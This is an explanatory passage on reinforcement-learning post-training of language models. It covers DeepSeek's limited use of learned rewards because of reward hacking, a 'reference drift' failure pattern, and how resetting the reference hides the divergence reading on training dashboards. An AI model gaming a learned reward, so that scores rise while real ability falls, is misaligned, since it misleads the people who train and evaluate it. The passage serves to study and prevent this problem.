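DeepSeek's training recipe reflects the same difference between rewards. Guo and colleagues used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen models exploit such rewards in large-scale training. They did need a learned reward to make the final R1 model more helpful, but they used it only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because training on it for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run in the supplement, the helpfulness model's score rose while performance on competitive programming fell. They had trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with automatic checks as the main reward,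 resetting the reference throughout.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists this pattern as a common failure called "reference drift". The task reward rises steadily, the divergence from the frozen reference grows without limit, and scores on held-out questions fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The suggested remedies include a coefficient β of at least 0.001 and a fresh reference about every 100 steps. Verma cautions, however, that if the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, refreshing it makes it less effective, and recommends keeping the original reference and either raising β or stopping sooner.

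The entry gives practical advice without data from a particular run. Its warning signs, a rising reward and falling test scores, can also have another cause. Verma notes that they appear when training and testing format the prompts differently, and that a high rate of formatting errors in the tests indicates this mismatch.

A reset also makes reference drift harder to notice. Training dashboards usually show the divergence from the current reference, which is zero right after a reset, however far the model has moved since the start of training. Resetting the reference in response to a high reading therefore lowers the reading immediately without changing the model.
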